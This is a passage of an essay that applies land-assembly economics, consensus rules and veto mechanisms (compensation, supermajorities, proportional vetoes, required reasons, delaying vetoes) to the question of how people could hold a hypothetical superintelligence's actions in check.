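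Kominers and Weyl (2011), in *Concordance Among Holdouts*, conclude from the Mailath–Postlewaite theorem that large groups can't combine their property without some coercion, and look for a mild form of coercion. Kominers and Weyl (2010) introduced the problem with ten farmers and a buyer who wants to turn their land into an airfield worth 90. The buyer knows only that each farmer is equally likely to value his land at any whole number from 1 to 10. The ten farms are worth 55 in total on average, and more than 90 in only about one case in 100,000, so the airfield is almost always worth building.

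If the buyer offers 8 to each farmer, the chance that all ten accept is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even if he gives up his whole profit and offers 9, the chance is only 35%. With eminent domain at a price of 1, he always gets the land, but on average nine of the ten farmers lose.

Under the Concordance principle, the buyer makes the offer to the group. The rules fix each farmer's share of the price in advance, so nobody can gain by asking for a larger one. Suppose the buyer offers 80 and each farmer would get 8. The farmers report what their land is worth to them, and the sale goes ahead if the reports total no more than 80. Any farmer whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to what the change costs the others.

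Suppose that nine of the farmers value their land at 7, so each would gain 1, and the tenth values his at 10. The reports add up to 73, so the sale goes ahead and the tenth farmer loses 2. He could stop it by claiming a value of more than 17, but he would have to pay the 9 that this would cost the others. If his land were really worth 20 to him, he would pay the 9 to avoid losing 12. Either way, he does best by telling the truth. In effect, he can buy a veto for what it costs everyone else, as under the overlooked rule that Calabresi and Melamed described.

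Kominers and Weyl's proposal protects individual owners only approximately. Each owner would receive at least the best estimate of his loss that can be made from other people's information. He can't raise this estimate by lying, because his report doesn't affect it. The estimate would probably cover the loss of a farmer whose land resembles his neighbours', but it would miss the value he places on the land because his brother is buried there, if nobody else's information revealed the burial.

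The tax stops a lone objector from exaggerating, but it fails if two objectors cooperate. Suppose two farmers each claim their land is worth 1,000, and either claim alone would block the sale. Neither farmer changes the decision, so neither owes any tax. Two people who trusted each other could block every action of a superintelligence this way without paying. The superintelligence would have to detect such agreements, or cap claims and leave people whose losses exceed the cap unprotected.

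Heller and Hills (2008), in *Land Assembly Districts*, propose a more familiar form of collective choice. The owners in a neighbourhood facing compulsory purchase would decide together whether to sell, somewhat as condominium owners do, and would share in the gains. Some countries already let a large majority of flat owners sell a whole block over the objections of the rest. A developer would no longer face many separate vetoes, but bargaining with a single seller who had no competitor could still cause delay.

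A district suits people who all stand to lose something similar, such as the 8,000 inhabitants of a valley that the machine would flood. The others can outvote Ben or a single malicious neighbour, so neither can extort anything or block the plan alone. A district doesn't suit Ana, because she is the only one in her community who loses. If it contains all 100 people, they outvote her 99 to 1. If it contains only those who lose, she is its only member and can hold out as before. If its size is somewhere in between, whoever draws the boundary decides how much her objection counts.

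### When a superintelligence does the taking

A superintelligence could make some of these problems much smaller. Chicago's planners moved freeways to avoid churches, and a superintelligence could compare millions of alternatives to find one that spares almost everybody's attachments. It could also know what each person would accept and pay the full amount without forcing anyone to hire a lawyer. If money can repair a loss, such as damaged crops or a noisy year, there seems little reason to let one person hold up a cure when the superintelligence could easily pay her more than she lost.

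Money cannot make up for other losses, such as death. Suppose an action gives each of 8.2 billion people a thousandth of a unit, a ten-thousandth of what Ben gains from the original action. Together they gain 8.2 million units. If the assessor values a death at 1,000 units, as in the disease example, that is enough to pay for 8,200 deaths. The machine would go ahead, although only the heirs of the people it killed could receive the money.

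The law doesn't leave everything to prices either. Calabresi and Melamed note that the same house can have different protection in different situations. A neighbour needs the owner's consent to buy it, the state can take it for compensation, and a drunk owner can't sell it at all. They also note that people would not accept a liability rule for rape, whatever figure a court set. A designer could likewise keep the veto for harms such as death and serious injury, and use compensation for the rest. This would protect people where they most need it, but it would give objectors a reason to present ordinary losses as irreparable. Ben might claim that the factory's noise endangered his heart. Someone would have to judge such claims, although a heart condition is easier to check than a motive.

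Methods that charge people for objecting are harder to repair, because a person with no money can't state a high price or pay a tax to block a sale. The machine could give everyone an equal allowance to spend on protection. With an allowance of 10 units a year and a charge of 20% of the value protected, each person could protect things worth 50. That is plenty for Ana, but a sick woman who depends on care worth 1,000 to her would need an allowance of 200. To give larger allowances to people with more to lose, the machine would already have to know how much they stand to lose.

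Compensation also limits a government partly because its money is limited. A city that must pay for a block of houses has a reason to ask whether it needs all of them. A machine that creates great wealth could easily pay almost any bill, and if it also runs the economy, it decides what the money will buy. Grossman, Pincus and colleagues (2019), in *Second-best mechanisms for land assembly and hold-out problems*, conclude that eminent domain can show neither whether a project is efficient nor what compensation is adequate. They propose an auction among interested buyers, with a minimum price high enough to compensate every owner fully. If only one superintelligence acts for everyone, there may be no rival bidder.

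In New London the city chose the project and judged its benefits, but a court could still set the price. A superintelligence might do all of this itself. Even if it never lied, the price would depend on whether its designers had told it to estimate the farm's market value or the amount Ana would accept. It could also lower the price without meaning to. Under American law the government pays what the property is worth on the day it files its case, and the government chooses that day. Munch argued that the prospect of a taking can lower prices, as tenants leave and owners stop maintaining their buildings. If a machine announced that it would flood Ana's valley in ten years, her neighbours might move away and the school might close, until she would accept 5 for a farm that had been worth 20 to her. The designers could require the machine to use values from before the announcement, but it would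 then have to estimate what the valley would have been like without its plans.

The same assessor would have to protect the 49% from a majority with a mild wish to hurt them. If each of 51 people would pay 1 unit to hurt the other 49, and each of those 49 would lose 1,000, the majority would owe 49,000 units for something worth 51 to them, so they would drop the plan. A liability rule stops this persecution as long as the assessor values the victims' losses correctly. It would fail if the assessor valued each loss below about 1.04 units, perhaps because the rule covered only lost property or the majority had written the definition of harm. Under a unanimity rule, any one of the 49 could have stopped the plan without proving his loss.

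## Limiting a veto by number, reason or time

A designer who wants people to keep some power to refuse, but doesn't want to give Ben and Cleo a full veto, can weaken the veto instead of replacing it with compensation. An objection might count only if enough other people share it or only if the objector gives a reason, or it might delay an action for a limited time.

### Requiring more than one objector

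The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell faced this trade-off in an 1896 essay on taxes, later translated as *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958). According to *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009), he argued that if public spending needed unanimous consent, everyone would get benefits in line with the tax they paid. He then relaxed the requirement to three quarters or seven eighths, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*. This kept a few people from blocking what nearly everyone wanted, though some might have to pay for things they didn't want.

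James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned this into a general theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They weighed the harm others can do to a person by outvoting her against the cost of reaching a decision. As the required share of votes rises, the harm shrinks, disappearing at unanimity. The cost of deciding rises, steeply near unanimity, because each person who has not yet agreed can ask for more. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two, so it should require more votes for decisions that could hurt people badly.

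For a rough estimate, suppose that 100 people decide independently and that each agrees to a worthwhile action with probability 0.85, as the land assembly experiments suggested.

| Consents needed out of 100 | Chance that the action passes | People it can hurt who can't stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 11 million | 0 |
| 95 | 0.2% | 5 |
| 88 (seven eighths) | 25% | 12 |
| 75 (three quarters) | 99.7% | 25 |

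Among billions of people, chance hardly affects whether an action passes. If 15% of them refuse each action, every action passes under a three-quarters rule and none passes under a seven-eighths rule.

If blocking an action takes two objections, none of our three people can do it alone. Nobody needs to pay Ben, and Cleo can't spoil the action by herself, but Ana loses 20 unless the machine also compensates her. If it takes three objections, Ana, Ben and Cleo can block the action together, although they want different things.

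The threshold has to be higher than the number of people who would block out of malice and lower than the size of the smallest group worth protecting, and there may be no such number. If one person in a million would veto anything, that is about 8,200 people worldwide. A threshold of 10,000 objections would usually stop them, but it would also stop the 8,000 people whose valley the machine plans to flood from vetoing the plan. Ana, alone on her farm, could veto only if the threshold were one.

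A threshold also changes how extortion works. Under a three-quarters rule, Ben needs 25 partners. If 26 people who gain from the action threaten to veto it, the other 73 who gain would pay up to 730 between them, or about 28 for each member of Ben's group. But the 73 only have to win back one member to break the threat, so they can offer one person a little more than his share and keep the rest. Ben can guard against this by recruiting spare members, though each one reduces each member's share of the ransom.

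An outsider has an easier time, because the trick that let Victor block an action for two pennies under unanimity still works. Victor now needs 27 recruits, one more than it takes to block, so that no single veto is decisive. This costs him 27 pennies.

### A "no" that falls short of a veto

One problem with unanimity is that people have only one way to express doubt. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) study a rule that lets each person consent, dissent or veto. An action passes if enough people consent, for instance a majority, and nobody vetoes it.

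Suppose three people must decide on a reform that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each has a private clue that is right two times out of three. Under unanimity, a person whose clue is unfavorable knows that her vote matters only if the other two consent, which suggests that their clues were favorable. So in equilibrium she consents about a third of the time, and the group chooses correctly about 65% of the time. With the third option, she can dissent without ending the matter. Everyone then votes according to their clue, the majority decides, and the group is right 74% of the time, which is the best that three such clues allow.

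Bouton and colleagues prove that, in their model, nobody would object to replacing unanimity with this rule, even after learning their own interests. The result requires that members share some goal but are unsure how to reach it, that the group needs everyone's acquiescence, and that members can't pool what they know by talking beforehand. The model also has a second equilibrium, in which people ignore the new option and behave as they did under unanimity, but Bouton and colleagues consider it unlikely.

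The UN Security Council moved towards this rule in practice. Its charter, read literally, requires the five permanent members to concur, so an abstention would block a resolution. The members agreed early on not to treat abstentions as vetoes, and between 1946 and 1997 more than 28% of the 1,068 resolutions passed without the explicit support of all five. All five abstained on one resolution in December 1973.

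None of this restrains Ben or Cleo. In the model, anyone who dislikes the reform regardless of its merits vetoes it under both rules. Among billions of voters there will almost certainly be such a person, and then nothing passes. The rule does reduce accidental and half-hearted vetoes. It would help most where people's doubts contain information that the machine lacks, such as what it would be like to live with the result.

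Bouton and colleagues also suggest a version in which a proposal passes if it has a majority and no more than *f* vetoes. They conjecture that this would protect minorities larger than *f* while letting people voice ordinary doubts. The threshold *f* has the same problem as the threshold of 10,000.

### Apartment blocks and government bonds

Owners of flats in an old building face a small version of the problem. Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan each set their own majority for selling or rebuilding.

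| Place | Majority that can bind the others | Protection for those who refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore (1999 law) | 90%, or 80% once the block is ten years old | a sale fails if an objector would get less than he paid, or if the organisers acted in bad faith |
| Hong Kong | 90% at first, later as little as 65% for the oldest buildings | a tribunal must find redevelopment justified and the offers fair, and the building goes to public auction |
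| Japan (from April 2026) | 80%, or 75% for buildings with serious defects, or two-thirds after a disaster | owners who go ahead must buy out the others at market price |

Japan has changed how condominium votes treat owners who are absent or can't be found. Chambers' *Amendment of the Act on Building Unit Ownership* reports that both used to count as votes against. Courts may now remove untraceable owners from the count, and ordinary decisions such as repairs need only a majority of those who take part. Japanese Law Translation's *Amendment Act for Facilitating Management and Revitalization of Condominiums*, a government outline, gives the example of a proposal supported by two owners out of five, which used to fail but now passes if only three take part. Rebuilding still needs its full share of all the owners who can be traced.

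The Japanese magazine Friday describes an elderly owner who has moved into a care home. With a court's certification, her neighbours can leave her out of the count. A worldwide veto would raise the same question of how to count silent people on a far larger scale, since many would never hear of a proposal. Counting silence as refusal would block everything, but leaving silent people out would remove the protection from those least able to defend themselves.

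The lower threshold applies only to buildings with particular faults, such as weak earthquake resistance, poor fire safety or walls that may fall on passers-by. These faults are easier to check than an owner's motives. But Chambers warns that disputes about the grounds for a similar concession, which covers alterations to shared areas, end in court. It advises getting the ordinary majority if the facts are unclear. A lower threshold for urgent cases also gives people a reason to make their case look urgent. If a superintelligence had a 75% rule for emergencies and its designers had defined the word loosely, it would classify many situations as emergencies.

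Tenants have no vote, although Chambers cites a survey finding that 87% of the older buildings contain rented flats. Once the owners vote to rebuild, a tenant's lease can end six months after an owner asks to end it, even if the building is sound. The tenant can stay until the owner pays compensation.

Japan expects its changes to raise the total number of blocks rebuilt or otherwise renewed from 472 in 2024 to 1,000 within five years, which is modest when about 1.37 million flats are over 40 years old. Fukui (2025) calls earlier amendments ad hoc and ineffective, but agrees that the cost of reaching agreement among owners justifies government intervention.

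These majorities can be bought. In Hong Kong the applicant is usually a developer who has already bought most of the flats and wants the rest, so the 90% or 65% may be one company instead of many neighbours who agree. In Singapore, some members of the committee that arranged the sale of Horizon Towers had bought extra flats there shortly before, and in 2009 the Court of Appeal cancelled the S$500 million deal because the committee had not acted in good faith. A rule for humanity would at least have to count people instead of property.

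Singapore's protection against financial loss is the most interesting for Ana because it gives individuals a small veto within a majority rule. One owner can stop a sale that 99% support if he would get less than he paid. The rule does not protect a widow who bought cheaply forty years ago, however much the flat means to her.

Lenders to governments faced a similar problem. After Argentina stopped paying its debts in 2001, holders of about 93% of the bonds eventually accepted much less than they were owed. A few hedge funds refused, sued in New York and in 2016 collected several times what they had paid for their bonds. Most new international government bonds now contain collective action clauses, which let a majority, typically 75%, bind everyone. Under older versions, the holders of each bond issue voted separately, so a fund could buy just over a quarter of one small issue and block its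 restructuring. Newer clauses allow a single vote across all issues, provided that everyone gets the same offer. Bonds controlled by the borrower don't count, so a government can't vote on its own relief. The same offer is fair to lenders who have all lost money in the same way, but it may not be fair to Ana, whose loss is unlike anyone else's.

### Sharing out the power to strike options

A threshold applies to one proposal at a time. If the machine instead offers a menu of options, people can divide the blocking power among themselves. The French economist Hervé Moulin worked out how in 1981. With *n* people and *m* options, any *t* people who agree can strike out ⌈*t* × *m*/*n*⌉ − 1 options, which is their share of the population times the number of options, rounded up, minus one. With 1,000 options, one person in a community of 100 can strike 9, and a tenth of any large population can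 together strike 99.

The subtraction guarantees that at least one option survives. If each of the 100 people could strike 10 options, together they could strike all 1,000, but at 9 each they leave at least 100. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) cites Moulin's result that no rule treating everyone alike can eliminate more options without risking a deadlock in which none are left. Often many options survive, about half on average if preferences are random, so the designer needs another rule to choose among them.

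Ben and Cleo become much less dangerous if each person can veto only nine options. Suppose the best option gives the others 960 and the tenth best gives them 950. Ben can veto the best nine, so the others would pay him at most 10 not to, and Cleo can make them lose at most 10. Ana can veto the nine options that are worst for her, which protects her completely if only nine options use her land.

All of this depends on which options are on the menu. If only one option contains the cure, Ben and Cleo can each strike it. The machine could offer ten versions of the cure, which is enough to defeat either of them, or twenty to defeat both. But it could also offer ten plans that flood Ana's farm, and she could strike only nine. Whoever writes the menu could also add nine plans that are even worse for her, so that she wastes her strikes on them. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and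 Negative Votes* (2025) shows similar waste in a related system, where one group uses its influence to exclude a candidate who has no supporters and would have lost anyway, and then has too little left to elect the candidate it wants.

If 8.2 billion people choose among 1,000 options, one person can't strike any, and striking even one takes more than 8.2 million people. Adding options doesn't change the share of them that a group can strike. The 8,000 people in the valley could strike about one option in a million, which helps them only if plans to flood the valley are that rare.

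Researchers have begun applying the idea to options written by AI. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) uses it to choose a policy for an AI system whose users want different things. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, use it to choose a statement that a divided public could accept. Since a language model can write endless statements, they weight each one by how likely the model is to write it. If a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time, a minority of just over 1% can block the insult. Under the voting rule in the Habermas machine, an AI tool for finding common ground, a slight majority that preferred the insult could make it win.

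Their method draws a sample of statements, then has randomly chosen people, one at a time, strike the statement they like least until one remains. The sample doesn't have to grow with the population, but the guarantee becomes approximate, and groups below a chosen size get no protection. Setting that size at 1% of the population, or 82 million people for all of humanity, takes about 1.5 million statements under their formula for 95% confidence. Protecting groups a tenth as large takes over a hundred times as many statements, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no method based on such samples can do fundamentally better.

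They tested the method on six political topics with 100 simulated voters, all played by a language model, so the results are weak evidence about real people. They scored each winning statement by the share of voters one would have to ignore before no group could justly block it, so lower is better. Proportional vetoes averaged below 0.2% on every topic. On abortion, choosing the statement that the most voters ranked first scored 8.7%, worse than picking one at random. A language model that wrote its own compromise did fairly well with a mixed group. With only conservative voters, its compromise on abortion scored 28% when it was given only the topic, and still 11% when it also had descriptions of the voters.

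*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reports that summaries written by language models consistently underrepresent minority views. If an AI draws up the options from such summaries, a minority can veto the options it hates, but the ones it wants may never appear. Chooi and colleagues accept that people would first have to agree on how the AI generates options.

Theorists are still extending the method. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) adapts it to choosing several options at once. This would suit a machine that adopts whole packages of actions. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a family of rules that give up some protection for minorities to get a better overall result.

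### Objections that need an answer

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards for the internet, looks for "rough consensus" and tries not to decide by majority. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a working group has to address every objection but doesn't have to accommodate it. A chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal, and Resnick wants the humming to start a discussion instead of ending one.

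Under this approach, five objectors may prevent consensus on a proposal that a hundred people support if the five have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with. A proposal with five supporters and a hundred objectors may still have consensus if the group has answered every objection. Hiring people to object therefore achieves little, since a hundred paid objectors with one bad argument count for no more than one.

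Ana's reason is that the action costs her 20. The machine has to respond to it, perhaps by moving the factory or compensating her, and may then go ahead. Neither Ben nor Cleo has a reason they can admit to, but Cleo has a strong motive to search for one. If she discovers that the factory would poison the river, her motive doesn't matter. Requiring a reason therefore has an advantage over filtering for malice, because the machine can check whether the factory would poison the river without judging Cleo.

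She can also make reasons up. If each takes a day to answer and she invents one a day, she can block the action for as long as she likes. Resnick complains of unresolved issues that keep returning to the agenda, and of compromises made only to satisfy everyone's pet peeve. Somebody has to be able to close an issue and refuse old objections in new words. At the IETF the chair does this, but it is hard to say which objections should count. A draft of Resnick's document said that only "well-informed" responses that justified their position could really count. The IETF's record of the review shows that one reviewer objected that he could be the marketing man for a feature and so be very well informed about it. He preferred to ask for well-argued responses, though he wasn't entirely happy with that wording either.

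An IETF participant who thinks a chair has been unfair can appeal, and a company that dislikes a standard can usually ignore it, but Ana can't ignore a dam. If the machine proposes the action, answers the objections and decides whether its answers are good enough, she has only the right to a reply. An independent panel could judge the answers, but then the panel would hold the real veto.

Requiring a reason is worst for people whose losses are hard to argue about. If someone objects that "my brother is buried here", the machine can acknowledge this and explain that the cure matters more. It may be right, but giving the reason has not protected the person who objected. A designer could list some reasons that always stop an action, as an owner's financial loss stops a sale in Singapore, but Ben would then study the list for a reason he could use.

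The European Union requires both reasons and enough votes to force a review of a proposed law. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that the proposal deals with something better left to individual countries. If parliaments holding a third of the votes send reasoned objections, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it can keep the proposal if it explains why. Parliaments reached this threshold three times between 2012 and 2016. The Commission withdrew one proposal, on the right to strike, though it denied that the objection was correct. It kept the other two.

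### Vetoes that only delay

Britain's House of Lords could once reject any bill. Since the Parliament Act of 1911 it has been able only to delay most bills, at first for about two years and since 1949 for about one. It can delay bills on taxing and spending for only a month. Most other bills can become law without the Lords' consent if the elected House of Commons passes them again in the next session. The Commons used this power only seven times between 1911 and 2004, partly because the two houses usually compromise before the year is up.

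Suppose a veto in the community of 100 delays an action for a year, and people value a gain next year at 90% of the same gain today. If Ben delays the action, the others lose 96 instead of 960, so he can demand at most a tenth as much. But he also loses 1 instead of 10, so his threat is no harder to carry out. Cleo, who gains 0.011 for each unit the others lose, gains about 1.06 from a year's delay and loses 1, so she still vetoes. The rule limits the damage from a veto but doesn't deter either of them.

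A time limit on each person's veto does not help if people can delay in turn. A hundred people with a year each could hold up an action for a century, and everyone in the world, with one minute each, could hold it up for more than 15,000 years. All objections to a proposal therefore have to run at the same time. The designer must also decide what happens when the machine revises its plan. If every revision restarts the time limit, objectors can demand small changes forever. If revisions never restart it, the machine can wait until the limit expires and then add something harmful. The Parliament Acts deal with this by requiring the bill to be essentially the same the second time, apart from changes that the passage of time makes necessary and amendments from the Lords.

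A delay can also turn into a veto when circumstances change. The Lords twice rejected a bill to give Ireland its own parliament. When it became law without their consent, in September 1914, Britain had been at war for six weeks. Parliament suspended the law for the duration of the war, and it never took effect.

The harm done by a year's delay depends on the action. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so one person who delayed a cure for a year would cause more deaths than most wars. Delaying a new dam by a year may do little harm. The length of a veto could therefore depend on the harm of waiting, but the machine would probably have to estimate that harm itself, and a high estimate would shorten the time people have to object to its plans.

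Delay is useful to Ana because it gives her time to look for a better site, persuade the neighbours or show that the assessor has undervalued her farm. The 8,000 people in the valley have a better chance than she does of winning wider support in a year, because more people know them. If nobody changes their mind, the farm is flooded a year later. A person whom an action would kill would gain only an extra year of life in that case.

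Britain kept the House of Lords' absolute veto for one kind of bill, those that would let a parliament last longer than five years, because a government that had cancelled the next election could wait for any delay to end. A delaying veto over a superintelligence would need a similar exception for actions that remove people's power to object.
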